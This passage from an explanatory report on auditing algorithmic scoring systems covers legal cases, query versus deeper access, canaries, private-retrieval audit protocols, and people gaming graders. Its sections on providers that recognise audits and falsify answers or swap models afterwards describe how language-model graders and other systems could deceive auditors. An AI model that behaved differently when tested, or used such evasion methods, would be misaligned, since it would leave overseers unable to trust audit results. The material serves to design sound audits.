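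The judge did not order SAS to disclose anything. Under the ruling, if a public agency makes important decisions about jobs with secret algorithms that deny due process, the remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The judge rejected the teachers' other claims. One was that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational way to judge teachers, but the judge held that the Constitution lets governments use imprecise methods. The ruling came before trial, and the parties settled later in 2017.

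The judge used "accurate" to mean that SAS had calculated a score correctly by its own method and from the right data. Whether the score validly measured good teaching was a separate question.

Altering inputs would also have been difficult in Houston. Each teacher's score depended on the results of many other teachers' students, so an auditor would have needed a copy of the state's data and permission to rerun the software on it. With that access, the auditor could have altered one class's results and seen how many other teachers' scores changed.

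Two differences between the cases help explain their outcomes. Loomis could see the answers that went into his scores, and the judge had other reasons for the sentence. The Houston teachers could not see most of the data behind their scores, and the district had made low scores a ground for dismissal. Loomis and the teachers both relied on duties that the Constitution imposes on government. Private employers and lenders have no such duties, so the applicants suing Workday and Eightfold rely on discrimination and consumer-reporting laws.

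### Fake accounts and the anti-hacking law

An auditor who tests a hiring website may need to invent applicants. Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, planned to create fictitious job seekers and vacancies on sites such as LinkedIn and Monster. They would then test whether race, gender or age affected how the sites ranked the job seekers. Their plan broke the sites' terms of service, which banned fake accounts or false information.

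The researchers worried that their research might also be a crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, punishes anyone who obtains information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding the access they are allowed. A Justice Department official said he did not expect the department to prosecute research like this, but testified that a prosecution was not impossible. The researchers asked a court to rule on the question before they began.

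In *Sandvig v. Barr* (March 2020), a judge of the US District Court for the District of Columbia held that merely violating a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Because the plaintiffs' planned research was therefore not criminal under the Act, the judge dismissed the case without deciding whether the constitutional right to free speech protects such research.

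The US Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that a police officer had not exceeded his authorised access by searching a database he was allowed to use, even though his purpose was forbidden. But it left open whether contracts and policies, as well as technical barriers, can limit someone's access.

Auditors still face other legal risks. The law firm ZwillGen (2020) notes that *Sandvig* doesn't bind courts outside the District of Columbia. An employment lawyer's summary on LexBlog adds that website owners can still sue people who break their terms, and that other federal and state laws may apply. *Another Court Significantly Limits the Scope of Criminal CFAA* (2020), on Eric Goldman's law blog, asks whether a cease-and-desist letter could revoke someone's permission to use a site, and what sets the limits of access behind a login screen if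 the terms of service don't. These questions matter for commercial essay graders and hiring tools because auditors normally have to log in to use them. Applying for a real loan with an invented income would carry further risks, including an accusation of fraud.

Wilson and Mislove planned to pay any required fees and to state in every fake profile or vacancy that it was not real, so that nobody would waste time on it. This unusual statement could affect the scores. If it lowers both scores in a pair equally, the comparison still works. But if the software gives every profile with the statement the lowest possible score, differences in race or gender will appear to have no effect. The auditor should therefore check that labelled profiles with very different qualifications get different scores. Real volunteers, like those who supplied their résumés for the Humantic AI and Crystal audit, are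 a safer choice if the auditor can find enough of them.

### Whether queries are enough

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit, even if the auditor can submit any input. There are too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and may miss rare failures. They can't separately test parts of the system, such as a filter that screens inputs before they reach the model. A developer that knows what the auditor will test can change the answers to those inputs without fixing the underlying fault. Explanations based only on inputs and outputs are often unreliable, and auditors who find a fault this way learn little about how to repair it.

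Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, rejected these arguments in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), on her blog mathbabe. She writes that she doesn't have to guess which inputs matter, because she uses all the historical data she can get and examines how the system treated real people. In her view, an auditor's job is to find out whether something is going wrong, such as a system treating Black patients badly, and finding the cause is a job for the engineers who fix it. She argues that an auditor who was also paid for repairs would have a conflict of interest, because they would have a reason to find faults that are easy to repair.

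Part of this dispute is about the meaning of "black-box". Casper and colleagues use "black-box access" to mean queries alone. O'Neil uses "black-box" for an audit that ignores the inside of the system but draws on records of its past decisions, which companies or regulators provide. An outsider with only query access doesn't have those records. Under Casper and colleagues' definitions, access to the records would probably count as outside-the-box access, since they describe how the company has used the system. O'Neil's reply therefore doesn't show that queries alone are enough.

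Records show how many real people a system rejected but, as with the school district's old essays, they rarely show which property of an application was responsible. They also can't show how the system would treat an application unlike any it has received. Testers can isolate the responsible property by querying the system, but they can't tell from queries how many people it affected.

Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning is still biased. O'Neil doesn't think an auditor should care about the reasoning as long as the system consistently passes a good set of tests. The imaginary hiring tool that assigned random numbers, for example, would pass a comparison of groups. O'Neil could answer that the auditor should run other tests too, and submitting the same résumé twice would expose the random scoring without anyone looking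 inside the system. For scoring systems, then, the choice of tests often matters more than whether the auditor can see the weights.

Their examples also involve different risks. O'Neil is mainly concerned with groups of people whom a system treats badly, and a large set of records is good evidence of that. Casper and colleagues are also concerned with general-purpose AI models that might have hidden dangerous abilities or respond harmfully to a rare input. If a test finds no change in 299 random pairs, there could still be an effect in up to 1% of cases. That result might be reassuring for an essay grader, but much less so for a system where a single failure could cause a disaster.

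Cen and Alur take a position between the two, treating black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have. In their view, querying a system reveals less of the company's technology than inspecting its weights would, but can't show whether the developers followed good practice. How much more access an auditor needs depends on the claim being tested. New York City's hiring law, for example, requires selection rates by sex and race, so Cen and Alur doubt that an auditor with representative data would need more than queries.

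Access to data also depends on which side has the burden of proof. If a regulator presumes that a hiring tool is lawful until an auditor proves otherwise, the employer has a reason to release as little data as possible. If the regulator instead presumes that the tool is unlawful until the employer shows that it complies, withholding evidence hurts the employer. A legislature could therefore put the burden on employers to encourage disclosure without abolishing trade secrets, though small companies might find it expensive to prove that they comply.

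Deeper access doesn't have to make the secrets public either. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their own analyses on a model without being able to copy its weights, or having them work in a secure research facility. Similarly, under the European Court's solution in CK's case, the authority or court can examine a secret without passing it on to the customer. Some companies would prefer auditors to use only queries. When the EU was drafting its AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It is reasonable for some questions, since an auditor couldn't learn how many points an extra paragraph adds by reading a neural essay grader's code. But an auditor would need the vendor's records to find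 out whether the vendor had already discovered that fault in its own tests.

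## Providers that recognise the audit

An audit shows how a system treats ordinary users only if the provider answers the auditor's queries the same way it answers theirs. A provider that can recognise an auditor's queries could falsify its answers to them, or could fix only the faults that those queries would expose.

Meta did something close to the second in Japan. In 2024 Japanese regulators were angry about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta feared they would make it verify every advertiser's identity. Internal documents reviewed by Reuters (2025) show that Meta realised the regulators were judging its progress by searching the Ad Library, its public database of advertisements. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find scams there, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. According to the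 documents, they aimed to make such content "not findable". Within a few months the searches found fewer than 100 scam ads in a week, and none in the last four days. Japan did not impose the verification rule, and Meta later compiled lists of likely search terms for other countries.

Meta replies that this was not misleading, because it removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. But the regulators were using their searches to sample all the ads, and the sample stopped being representative once Meta had specifically removed ads that those searches returned. Meta had also begun a wider crackdown, so part of the improvement may have extended beyond those results, but the regulators could not tell how much. The vendor of an essay grader could similarly filter out the one stock sentence that an auditor had used, while similar sentences still earned points.

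A provider can falsify its answers only if it recognises the audit while it is under way, which is often easy. Regulators currently have to notify a platform before auditing it (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025, *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*). Humantic AI received no notice but still identified its auditors within a week. An audit with altered inputs is especially easy to spot, because few ordinary customers submit the same essay five times with small changes.

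### How few answers have to change

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate how many answers a provider would have to falsify to pass a test of group fairness. The test compares the share of positive decisions in two groups and allows a gap of at most ε. Changing one decision in a group of 200 people moves that group's share by 1/200, so a change in the smaller group has the larger effect. If the true gap is *d* and the smaller group has *n*ₘᵢₙ people, the provider must change at least

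(|*d*| − ε) × *n*ₘᵢₙ

answers, rounded up. In their example, the auditor sends 400 queries, half from each group, and the gap is 0.01 too large. The provider can hide this by changing 0.01 × 200 = 2 answers.

Suppose an audit allows a gap of up to 0.10 between the approval rates for men and women, and a lender approves 120 of 200 men and 98 of 200 women. The gap is 0.60 − 0.49 = 0.11, so the lender fails. If it falsely tells the auditor that it would approve two more women, the gap falls to 0.10 and it passes. Cheating is even easier when the groups are unequal. With 360 men and 40 women, one false answer about a woman changes the gap by 0.025.

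### Canaries

A canary is an audit query whose true answer the auditor already knows. Here the true answer is the one the system gives ordinary users, which the auditor might get from a volunteer or through the provider's public service. If the auditor receives a different answer, the provider has treated the audit differently from ordinary use.

Godinot and colleagues give the probability that canaries expose a dishonest provider as

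1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)^*k*

where *n* is the number of queries in the audit, *m* the number of answers that the provider falsifies and *k* the number of canaries. The remaining symbol, *q*, is the probability that the provider fails to recognise a canary as one. Each canary catches the provider with probability *qm*/*n*, so all *k* of them miss with probability (1 − *qm*/*n*)^*k*.

If an audit has 400 queries and 20 canaries that the provider never recognises (*q* = 1), the auditor has a 1 − 0.995²⁰, or roughly 10%, chance of catching a provider that falsifies 2 answers. If the provider falsifies 40, the chance is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Canaries therefore work much better against a provider that has to falsify many answers than against one that only just fails the test. For a 95% chance of catching a provider that falsifies two answers, the auditor would have to know roughly 311 of the 400 answers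 in advance, and would have little need to ask the provider for them.

Choosing the canaries carefully helps a little. The lender in the example gains nothing by falsifying its answers about men it rejected or women it approved. If all 20 canaries come from the other 222 applicants, the chance of detecting two false answers rises from 10% to about 17%.

The formula also treats any mismatch as proof of manipulation. An honest provider with a noisy system would fail some canaries too, so the auditor has to allow for noise.

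### Hiding the audit in a larger set

Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol that stops the provider from learning which answers the auditor will use:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large candidate set, such as 4,000 loan applications. Either side can ask for additions or removals.
2. The provider runs its system on the whole set, stores the answers in a table and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest of it. The digest does not reveal the answers, but it lets the auditor check later that the provider has not altered the table.
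3. The auditor picks perhaps 400 of the applications at random, adds some canaries from the candidate set, and retrieves only those answers. A method called private information retrieval keeps the choice secret.
4. The auditor calculates the gap between the groups and checks the canaries.

The retrieval works by arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Suppose the table holds three scores, 3.5, 4.0 and 2.5, and the auditor wants the second. The auditor writes the list 0, 1, 0 and encrypts it. The provider multiplies each score by the matching encrypted number and adds the results, which amounts to 0 × 3.5 + 1 × 4.0 + 0 × 2.5 = 4.0. The provider can do this without seeing where the 1 is, and only the auditor can decrypt the result. Because the provider uses every entry in the table for each retrieval, the entries it uses don't reveal which score the auditor chose.

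Godinot and colleagues estimated the benefit on three datasets, assuming that the provider wanted to hide half of its gap. They calculated the number of false answers and put it into the canary formula, but did not run a dishonest provider against an auditor. The table shows some of the resulting chances of detection with 20 canaries.

| Data and groups compared | Provider knows the audit set | Audit set hidden |
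|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, by race | 36.5% | 60.1% |
| COMPAS, by sex | 20.7% | 36.9% |
| Credit-card defaults, by sex | 8.6% | 16.6% |
| Hate speech on Twitter, by language | 0.6% | 1.1% |

The chance of detection roughly doubles, though it stays near 1% for the tweets, where the gap was tiny and the smaller group made up only 8% of the data.

These figures probably overstate the benefit. The chance that canaries catch the provider depends on the share of answers it falsifies, not the number. If the candidate set is twice as large as the audit, closing the same gap takes twice as many false answers but the same share of the total. Detection improves only because the provider has to allow for chance. If it brought the gap in the candidate set down exactly to the tolerance, about half of all random audit sets would still fail, so it has to falsify a larger share of answers.

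Godinot and colleagues work out how much further with a formula for a number of false answers that is enough to pass 80% of the time, though not necessarily the smallest such number. In all seven of their settings, the formula's safety margin is wider than the tolerance, so in their calculation the provider removes its whole gap instead of half. For COMPAS and race, that takes 156 false answers. By a normal approximation, about 94 would give the provider an 80% chance of passing, and 20 canaries would then catch it about 42% of the time, which is still better than 36.5% but far from double.

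Retrieving one answer took about 1 millisecond from a 128-kibibyte table, which can hold a million yes-or-no answers, and 3.6 seconds from an 8-gibibyte table. These times exclude preparing the table and scoring the candidate set. For a grader like Walsh and Ivan's, which uses paid calls to a language model, scoring thousands of extra essays could easily be the main expense.

The greater obstacle is that the provider has to take part. A regulator might be able to require this, but an outsider with a subscription can't. The provider also sees the entire candidate set, so it could score the whole set with a specially prepared model, and the canaries would be the only defence. Godinot and colleagues mention a stronger design in which the provider runs its real model on encrypted inputs it can't read, but this is still slow and often requires changes to the model.

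### Checking answers against outside knowledge

An auditor without canaries can instead collect cases with known outcomes, as Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest. These could be photographs that people have labelled as smiling or not smiling. A provider that falsifies answers to even out its results for two groups will tend to get more of these cases wrong, so the auditor flags any provider whose error rate is above a threshold.

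The auditor has to keep the labelled cases secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a provider that knows these cases and the threshold can always find answers that look both fair and honest. For an essay grader, this rules out public collections such as ASAP. The mix of labels must also differ between the groups. If equal shares of the men and women in the photographs are smiling, correct answers are also fair, and in theory the method cannot catch a provider that evens out its results.

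Honest mistakes are a harder problem, because the auditor has to allow for them. If the best available models get 20% of cases wrong, the auditor can't reasonably set the threshold below 20%, so a provider whose real system gets 15% wrong can give some false answers without exceeding it. In tests on photographs of celebrities and on US census data, providers could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. Increasing the number of labelled cases from 100 to 5,000 reduced the gap a provider could hide to zero for recognising smiles, an easy task, but not for the other photograph task or for predicting who had a job. Essay marking is probably more like the harder tasks, because trained raters often disagree about marks.

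### Changes after the audit

A provider could also answer every query truthfully and replace its system once the auditor has gone. *Active Fairness Auditing* tries to guard against this by choosing queries whose answers limit which models the provider can switch to. It assumes that the auditor knows what type of model the provider uses, and that the provider will not contradict an earlier answer, because the auditor could repeat the query and notice. The auditor keeps asking until all models of that type that fit the answers have nearly the same gap between groups. The auditor's estimate then remains approximately correct whichever of those models the provider switches to.

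The lender whose score was linear in income and debt is an easy case, because three suitable scores determine the whole formula. Any other linear formula would change at least one of them. Random queries don't always constrain a provider this much. Suppose the auditor tests a random half of the applicants in one group, and the lender's type of model can assign any decisions to the other half. The lender could later reverse its decisions on the untested half and shift the gap by up to 0.5.

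Better queries wouldn't have helped with a model that flexible. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* proves that if a type of model can fit any set of decisions, no way of choosing queries protects the auditor better than random sampling, because the model's decisions on tested cases don't limit its decisions on untested ones. After an auditor has tested 10% of each group, the gap could still take any value in a range 1.8 wide, out of a possible 2 (from −1 to 1).

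Experiments on three tables of personal data fitted the theory. On the two larger tables, a provider using linear models had little freedom to change the gap after the audit. With the most flexible models, it had almost complete freedom on two of the three tables. The language models that now grade essays are more flexible still, so an auditor shouldn't expect any set of essays of practical size to stop vendors from changing the gap. This is a worst case, since a vendor would need a reason to replace its model in this way, and its customers might notice. Still, repeating the audit with new essays, at times the vendor can't predict, is more practical than searching for the perfect set of queries. It also catches changes that weren't meant to evade the audit. Godinot and colleagues recall that Facebook changed its algorithm without notice in 2020 while researchers were studying the algorithm's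 effect on political polarisation.

### Pooling results from several auditors

Several organisations can share an audit, each sending a modest number of its own queries. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026), the auditors tell each other only how many queries they sent about each group and how many of those received a positive decision. Adding up these counts gives the same gap between groups that a single auditor with all the queries would have found, and nobody has to reveal a patient's record or a job application.

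The new risk is that an auditor secretly works for the provider and reports invented counts. Biswas and colleagues compare each auditor with its own past reports rather than with the median of all auditors, because honest auditors with unusual queries also get unusual results. An honest auditor draws from the same pool of queries in every round of the audit, so its rates change only by chance. If a dishonest auditor keeps adjusting its counts to cancel out everyone else's, its rates vary by more than chance would explain. A report that differs from the auditor's own history by *S* standard deviations gets a weight of 1/(1 + *S*)², so at three standard deviations it gets a sixteenth of its normal weight.

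The test used 20 honest auditors, 1 to 19 dishonest ones, and a language model that guessed people's occupations from their biographies. Without a defence, the unfair model passed as fair in 97% of audits. Using the median reduced this to 24%, and the new method reduced it to 3%. In the two cases with the largest gaps, the model never passed under the new method, even when 19 of the 39 auditors were dishonest. The audits it still passed came from a case with a gap of 0.063, just above the tolerance of 0.05, where a small shift in the measured gap was enough for it to pass.

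A dishonest auditor who made up one set of rates and kept to it would look more consistent, but could no longer adjust those rates in response to the honest reports. The method also assumes that the provider can't distinguish audit queries from ordinary ones. It protects auditors from each other, but wouldn't help against a provider that recognised all of the auditors.

### From yes-or-no decisions to pairs of scores

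These defences are for decisions with a few possible outcomes and for gaps between groups. Godinot and colleagues expect their protocol to work for numerical outputs but list this as an open problem, so its guarantees don't yet cover an audit that compares an essay's score before and after an edit.

The reasoning behind the bound still applies. Suppose an edit raises scores by 0.3 points on average on a scale from 1 to 5, the auditor tests 200 pairs, and the tolerance is 0.1. To pass, the provider has to reduce the total difference between the paired scores by 0.2 × 200 = 40 points. One false score can reduce it by at most 4, so the provider must falsify at least 10 scores. Alternatively, it could lower the score of every edited essay by 0.2 points.

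If the provider falsifies 10 of 400 scores, 20 canaries have about a 40% chance of including at least one of them. If it makes 200 scores slightly false, every canary among the edited essays is wrong by 0.2 points, and one canary is enough to expose the provider when the grader has no noise. If repeat scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, the auditor has to average over several canaries. With 20 canaries, the mean difference has a standard error of about 0.09, so a shift of 0.2 is barely detectable.

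The true scores for these canaries have to come from ordinary use, for example from volunteers who submit the essays through their own accounts. A provider that keeps the texts it has scored could recognise a canary and repeat the earlier score, so the volunteers should submit some of the essays only after the audit.

Pairs, unlike group tests, also let a provider recognise two versions of an essay by their similarity and give both the same score. Hiding the audit in a candidate set wouldn't prevent this, because the provider would see both versions while scoring the set. Edits that change the meaning are a better defence. A provider that gave all similar texts the same score would also give it to an answer whose advice the auditor had reversed, and would fail that part of the audit. To pass both parts, it would need to know which edits matter. It could pay people to decide that during the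 audit, but this would be slow and expensive for hundreds of essays.

An auditor who suspects this kind of matching can submit only one version of each essay, chosen at random, and compare the average scores of the originals and the edited versions. The provider then has no second version to match, but the comparison is less precise than one using paired scores. If the standard deviation is 1.0 for scores across essays and 0.5 for differences within pairs, as in the earlier example, the auditor needs eight times as many essays in each group as there were pairs for the same precision.

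## Gaming by the people who are scored

People can learn to exploit a fault in a grader from the audit that exposes it. When Walsh and Ivan published the stock sentence that raised teamwork scores by an average of 0.17 points, other researchers could check the finding, but future candidates could also memorise the sentence. If auditors keep such a finding secret, however, the vendor is under less pressure to fix the fault, and anyone who discovers the trick on their own keeps the advantage.

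### Gaming and improvement

In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) distinguish gaming, which changes a person's score but not the quality it is meant to measure, from improvement, which raises both. In the earlier model, *S* = *aC* + *bF* + *E*, improvement raises *C* and gaming raises only *F*. A student improves by learning to organise an argument, and games the score by pasting in a second copy of the essay.

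Some cases are harder to classify as gaming or improvement. Miller and colleagues imagine a software company whose screening tool favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects, so applicants start contributing more. This is improvement if the work makes them better programmers, but gaming if good programmers merely tend to contribute more. An auditor who adds five contributions to a résumé sees the same rise in score either way, so the audit can't show which it is. That requires evidence about whether contributing improves people's skill.

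Gaming can do harm even when it breaks no rules. In *Strategic Classification* (2015), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues use "gaming" to mean tactics that are not dishonest but give someone an unintended advantage. In *The Algorithm Game* (2018), Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky point out that gaming often makes scores less accurate, wastes effort on both sides and affects groups unequally, because some people are less willing or able to do it.

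The scoring rule affects whether people improve their work or game the score. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) give the example of a teacher who grades students on a test and on homework. Studying raises both marks, cheating raises only the test mark, and looking up answers online raises only the homework mark. Suppose an hour of studying adds 3 points to each mark, while an hour of cheating or looking up answers adds 5 points to one of them. If only the test counts, an hour of cheating raises the grade by 5 points and an hour of studying raises it by 3. If the two marks count equally, an hour of studying still adds 3 points, but an hour of cheating or looking up answers adds only 2.5. A grader is therefore harder to game if it combines several features that rise together only when the work gets better.

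### When gaming pays

Hardt and colleagues model gaming as a two-player game. The scorer publishes a rule for accepting people, and each person then decides whether to change their input. A person who would otherwise be rejected makes the lowest-cost change that leads to acceptance, if the gain exceeds the cost. In the paper's units, acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so the person changes input *x* to an accepted input *y* if the cost *c*(*x*, *y*) is less than 2.

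Their example is a school that considers how many books a child's parents own, a number that predicts success at school. Suppose the school wants to admit children from homes with more than 100 books, a place is worth $400 to each family, and a book costs $10. Families will then buy up to 39 books to get in. If the school sets its cut-off at 101, any family with at least 62 books can reach it. If the school expects this and sets the cut-off at 140, a family with 101 books will buy the other 39, but a family with 100 won't, because the 40 books it needs would cost as much as the place is worth. The school admits exactly the children it wanted, but many of their parents have to buy books that nobody may read. And if some families would pay far more than $400, the higher cut-off favours them.

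Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam detection, using data from a Brazilian social network. A classifier designed to anticipate gaming was more accurate than a standard one even when spammers gamed the system only a little.

People may also be able to improve their qualifications. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models a case in which a low cut-off led many unqualified people to manipulate their features. A higher cut-off led most of them to improve instead, because manipulation was no longer enough to get them accepted.

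The model implies that the effort an edit takes matters to an auditor as well as its effect on the score. Memorising one sentence takes a minute, so even a gain of 0.17 points may be worth it to someone near the pass mark. Fewer people will try for a larger gain that takes months of work.

### The ETS susceptibility measure

ETS holds a patent on a way to measure how easily people can game a grader. The patent, Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019), *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines*, describes software that applies a list of tricks to a set of answers, alone and in combination. The measure is the highest mean score that any one combination produces, minus the mean of the original scores:

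susceptibility = max over combinations (mean score after the tricks) − mean original score

Here is an invented example with three answers and two tricks.

| Answer | Original | Repeated | Words from the question added | Both tricks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| **Mean** | 3.00 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 4.00 |

Using both tricks gives the highest mean, so the susceptibility is 4 − 3 = 1 point. The measure applies the same combination of tricks to every answer. If each student could pick the best version of their own answer, the scores would be 4, 4 and 5, an average gain of 1.33 points. Well-coached test takers might therefore gain more than the measured susceptibility.

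Higgins and colleagues tried the method on three scoring engines and ten questions. They repeated answers up to two extra times and added up to 30 words from the question and up to 30 academic words from a list. This gave 54 combinations, including no change. On four of the ten questions, the best combination raised one engine's average score by more than a point. Repeating answers two extra times raised that engine's scores by only 0.18 points on average, so an auditor who tested only repetition could have missed most of the problem.

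An outside auditor can calculate the same measure, although testing 54 combinations on 100 answers would take 5,400 queries. If the grader is noisy, the highest of the 54 averages will probably be partly due to luck, so the auditor should retest that combination on new answers.

The measure covers only the tricks on the list, so an engine with a susceptibility of zero could still give extra points for an unlisted phrase, such as the "loyalty gratitude friendship" that Singla and colleagues found with access to a model's internals.

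### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to send unusual answers to a person. The patent suggests flagging answers that are more than four standard deviations longer than average. If answers average 50 words with a standard deviation of 20, the limit is 130 words. A 50-word answer would exceed it if pasted in three times, but not twice.

Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer*, measured how often such filters wrongly flag real students' answers. One filter flagged answers in which most of the words were not in a dictionary. It worked well against nonsense but also flagged 3.6% of real answers. In an exam with 100,000 answers, 100 of them nonsense, people would have to read about 3,600 real answers to find at most 100 nonsense ones. A second filter, which flagged any answer containing a word absent from the training answers, caught more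 nonsense but also flagged over half of the real answers.

Another option is to remove the features that people can exploit. Ding and colleagues generated 25,000 nonsense answers, some from random characters and some by shuffling the words of correct answers. A grader that used features such as short strings of letters gave a score of zero to about 77% of them. A neural network gave zero to only 53%, although its scores for real answers agreed more closely with human scores.

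The strings of letters help the first grading system match the misspelling "bambboo" to "bamboo", because both contain "bam" and "amb". They also let random letters earn points. When the researchers removed these strings and all single-word features, the system rejected all the nonsense answers of most types. But its scores for real answers agreed less well with human scores, and the change would be hardest on students who know the answer but can't spell it.

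A developer can also add nonsense answers, marked as wrong, to the training data. Ding and colleagues found that adding 1,000 shuffled answers gave the best compromise. The grader then rejected most of the nonsense and lost less accuracy on real answers than with the other changes. It still accepted some nonsense, and this method may not stop tricks unlike those in the training data.

The graders in this study are old, so the exact figures may not apply to current graders. But the conflict is likely to persist, because a grader has to accept unusual correct answers while rejecting unusual wrong ones.

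When people make factual claims, the scorer can check some of them. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) model a lender that checks applicants' claims. In their example, an applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or invent assets at a cost of 0.2, with a further cost of 2 if caught. If the lender detects 5% of false claims, lying costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 on average, so the applicant lies. If it detects 40%, lying costs 1.0 on average, so the applicant earns the credential instead. The break-even detection rate is 20%.

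Checking lets the lender keep using a feature that is informative but easy to fake, but it will sometimes lead the lender to accuse honest people. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti therefore find that the best amount of checking is just enough to deter lying. They also find that a company that isn't harmed by false accusations will prefer harsh penalties and few checks, while a planner concerned with everyone's welfare would prefer milder penalties and more checks. Checking suits résumés better than essays, since a padded paragraph may not contain any false claims.

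### Coarser scores and fewer attempts

A provider can also make tricks harder to discover by reporting less detail. Suppose a noiseless grader scores essays from 1 to 5, the scores are evenly spread, and an edit adds 0.2 points. If the grader reports exact scores, comparing one essay with its edited version is enough to see the effect. If it rounds to whole grades, the grade differs in one such pair in five, and a 95% chance of seeing a difference takes 14 pairs. If it reports only pass or fail, the result differs in about one pair in 20, and the same chance takes 59 pairs.

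This may stop a student with one essay, but it also makes an honest audit more expensive. A coaching company with hundreds of clients can collect as many results as an auditor, and it has a commercial reason to keep them private.

Limits on resubmission have a similar drawback. If each account can submit five essays, an auditor who needs 299 pairs of essays must find 120 accounts. The coaching company can work within the limit because its clients are taking the test anyway. It could teach a phrase to a random half of them and compare the two groups' average scores. This would take more people than a paired test but no extra submissions.

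The provider could give approved auditors exact scores and unlimited queries while restricting everyone else. But then it would know which queries came from the auditors, so they would need canaries or some other way to check that the answers were genuine.

### A published score built to resist gaming

Website owners now edit their pages in the hope that AI search engines will cite them. *Scoring Without the Engine* (Bajemon and Rochet, July 2026) tests whether a score can resist gaming even when its formula is public. The paper presents a formula that rates a page's content from 0 to 100 using eleven measurements, such as how many statistics or quotable sentences it contains. Bajemon and Rochet both work for the company behind the score.

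The formula gives diminishing returns because it converts each measurement *u*, on a scale from 0 to 100, into 100 × √(*u*/100) before weighting it. Raising a measurement from 0 to 25 adds 50 points before weighting, while raising it from 75 to 100 adds only about 13. The formula also had to pass five tests. For example, stuffing a page with keywords must not raise its score, and duplicating the whole text must add no more than 2 points.

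They then altered 500 web pages. The most effective edit, adding quotations, raised scores by an average of 6.1 points, but adding eight times as much quoted material raised them by only 3.5 points. Adding large amounts of quotations, statistics and citations together raised scores by 4.5 points, while heavy keyword stuffing lowered them by 13.0.

The score was much worse at detecting manipulation. For heavy keyword stuffing, its AUC (the probability that it would rate a stuffed page below a comparable clean one) was 0.85, while a simple detector of repeated words had an AUC of 1.00. For three tricks that Bajemon and Rochet had not used in designing the score, its AUC was between 0.41 and 0.52, no better than guessing. The repetition detector detected two of the three fairly well, but no method they tried detected padding with generic marketing text. They recommend using the score alongside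 ordinary spam filters.

The 6-point limit was measured in tests and is not guaranteed to hold. The researchers prove that repeating an edit brings diminishing returns, but they don't prove that its first use has a small effect. They also used fixed edits, whereas a determined website owner could use the published formula to search for the highest-scoring version of a page.

Resistance to gaming matters only if the score measures something useful. This score had a rank correlation of only about 0.11 with how prominently AI search engines cited the pages. In a 2023 study, adding quotations, statistics or citations to pages got them cited more, but this no longer worked on any of the ten model families tested.

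### Whether secrecy prevents gaming

Companies often argue that people would game a score if they knew how it worked, and there is some evidence for this. Perelman's group built BABEL mainly from ETS's published description of e-rater, and without that description they would probably have needed more time and more test essays. Hardt and colleagues also accept that some classifiers may work well only if they are kept secret.

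But secrecy often fails. The boy in Virginia who repeated one sentence throughout his opening paragraph didn't need a technical description to try it. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that information leaks whenever people can observe decisions, and that secrecy gives insiders an advantage. In Germany, the OpenSCHUFA project collected volunteers' data to try to reconstruct a secret credit score. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an automated search substantially raised the ratings that a commercial grading service returned through its public interface.

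Secrecy can even make a scorer's decisions worse. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the "price of opacity" as the error rate when people have to guess the rule minus the error rate when they know it. The school with the cut-off of 140 books shows how this difference can become large. If the school keeps the cut-off secret and a rumour puts it at 135, families with 101 to 134 books will buy enough to reach 135, and families with 135 to 139 will buy none. The school will reject all of them because the rumour was off by five books, although it wanted them and would have admitted them if they had known the rule.

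Secrecy can also reduce the scorer's errors, because wrong guesses about the scoring rule sometimes keep out people whom the scorer should reject. In experiments with loan data, however, Ghalme and colleagues found that secrecy could increase errors considerably. It could also disproportionately harm people with few social connections, who have less to learn from because they see fewer of other applicants' results.

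Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that blanket claims about gaming are exaggerated. They ask how closely a feature is tied to what the decision should depend on, how easily people can change it, and whether changing it leads to wrong decisions. Length is a risky feature for an essay grader to disclose on all three counts. The age of a borrower's oldest account is much safer, because nobody can quickly make an account older.

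Their third question separates two kinds of audit finding. Publishing a stock sentence that earns extra points from a grader helps people get points they don't deserve, whereas revealing that a hiring tool deducts points for PDFs helps applicants avoid an undeserved deduction. Switching to plain text is gaming under Miller and colleagues' definition because it doesn't make anyone a better candidate, but it makes the score more accurate.

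A provider's warnings about gaming also deserve some scepticism. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) notes that these warnings can hide self-serving reasons for secrecy. A provider that objects to publication may be protecting the fairness of its test, or it may not want customers to learn about a fault.

### Telling the provider first

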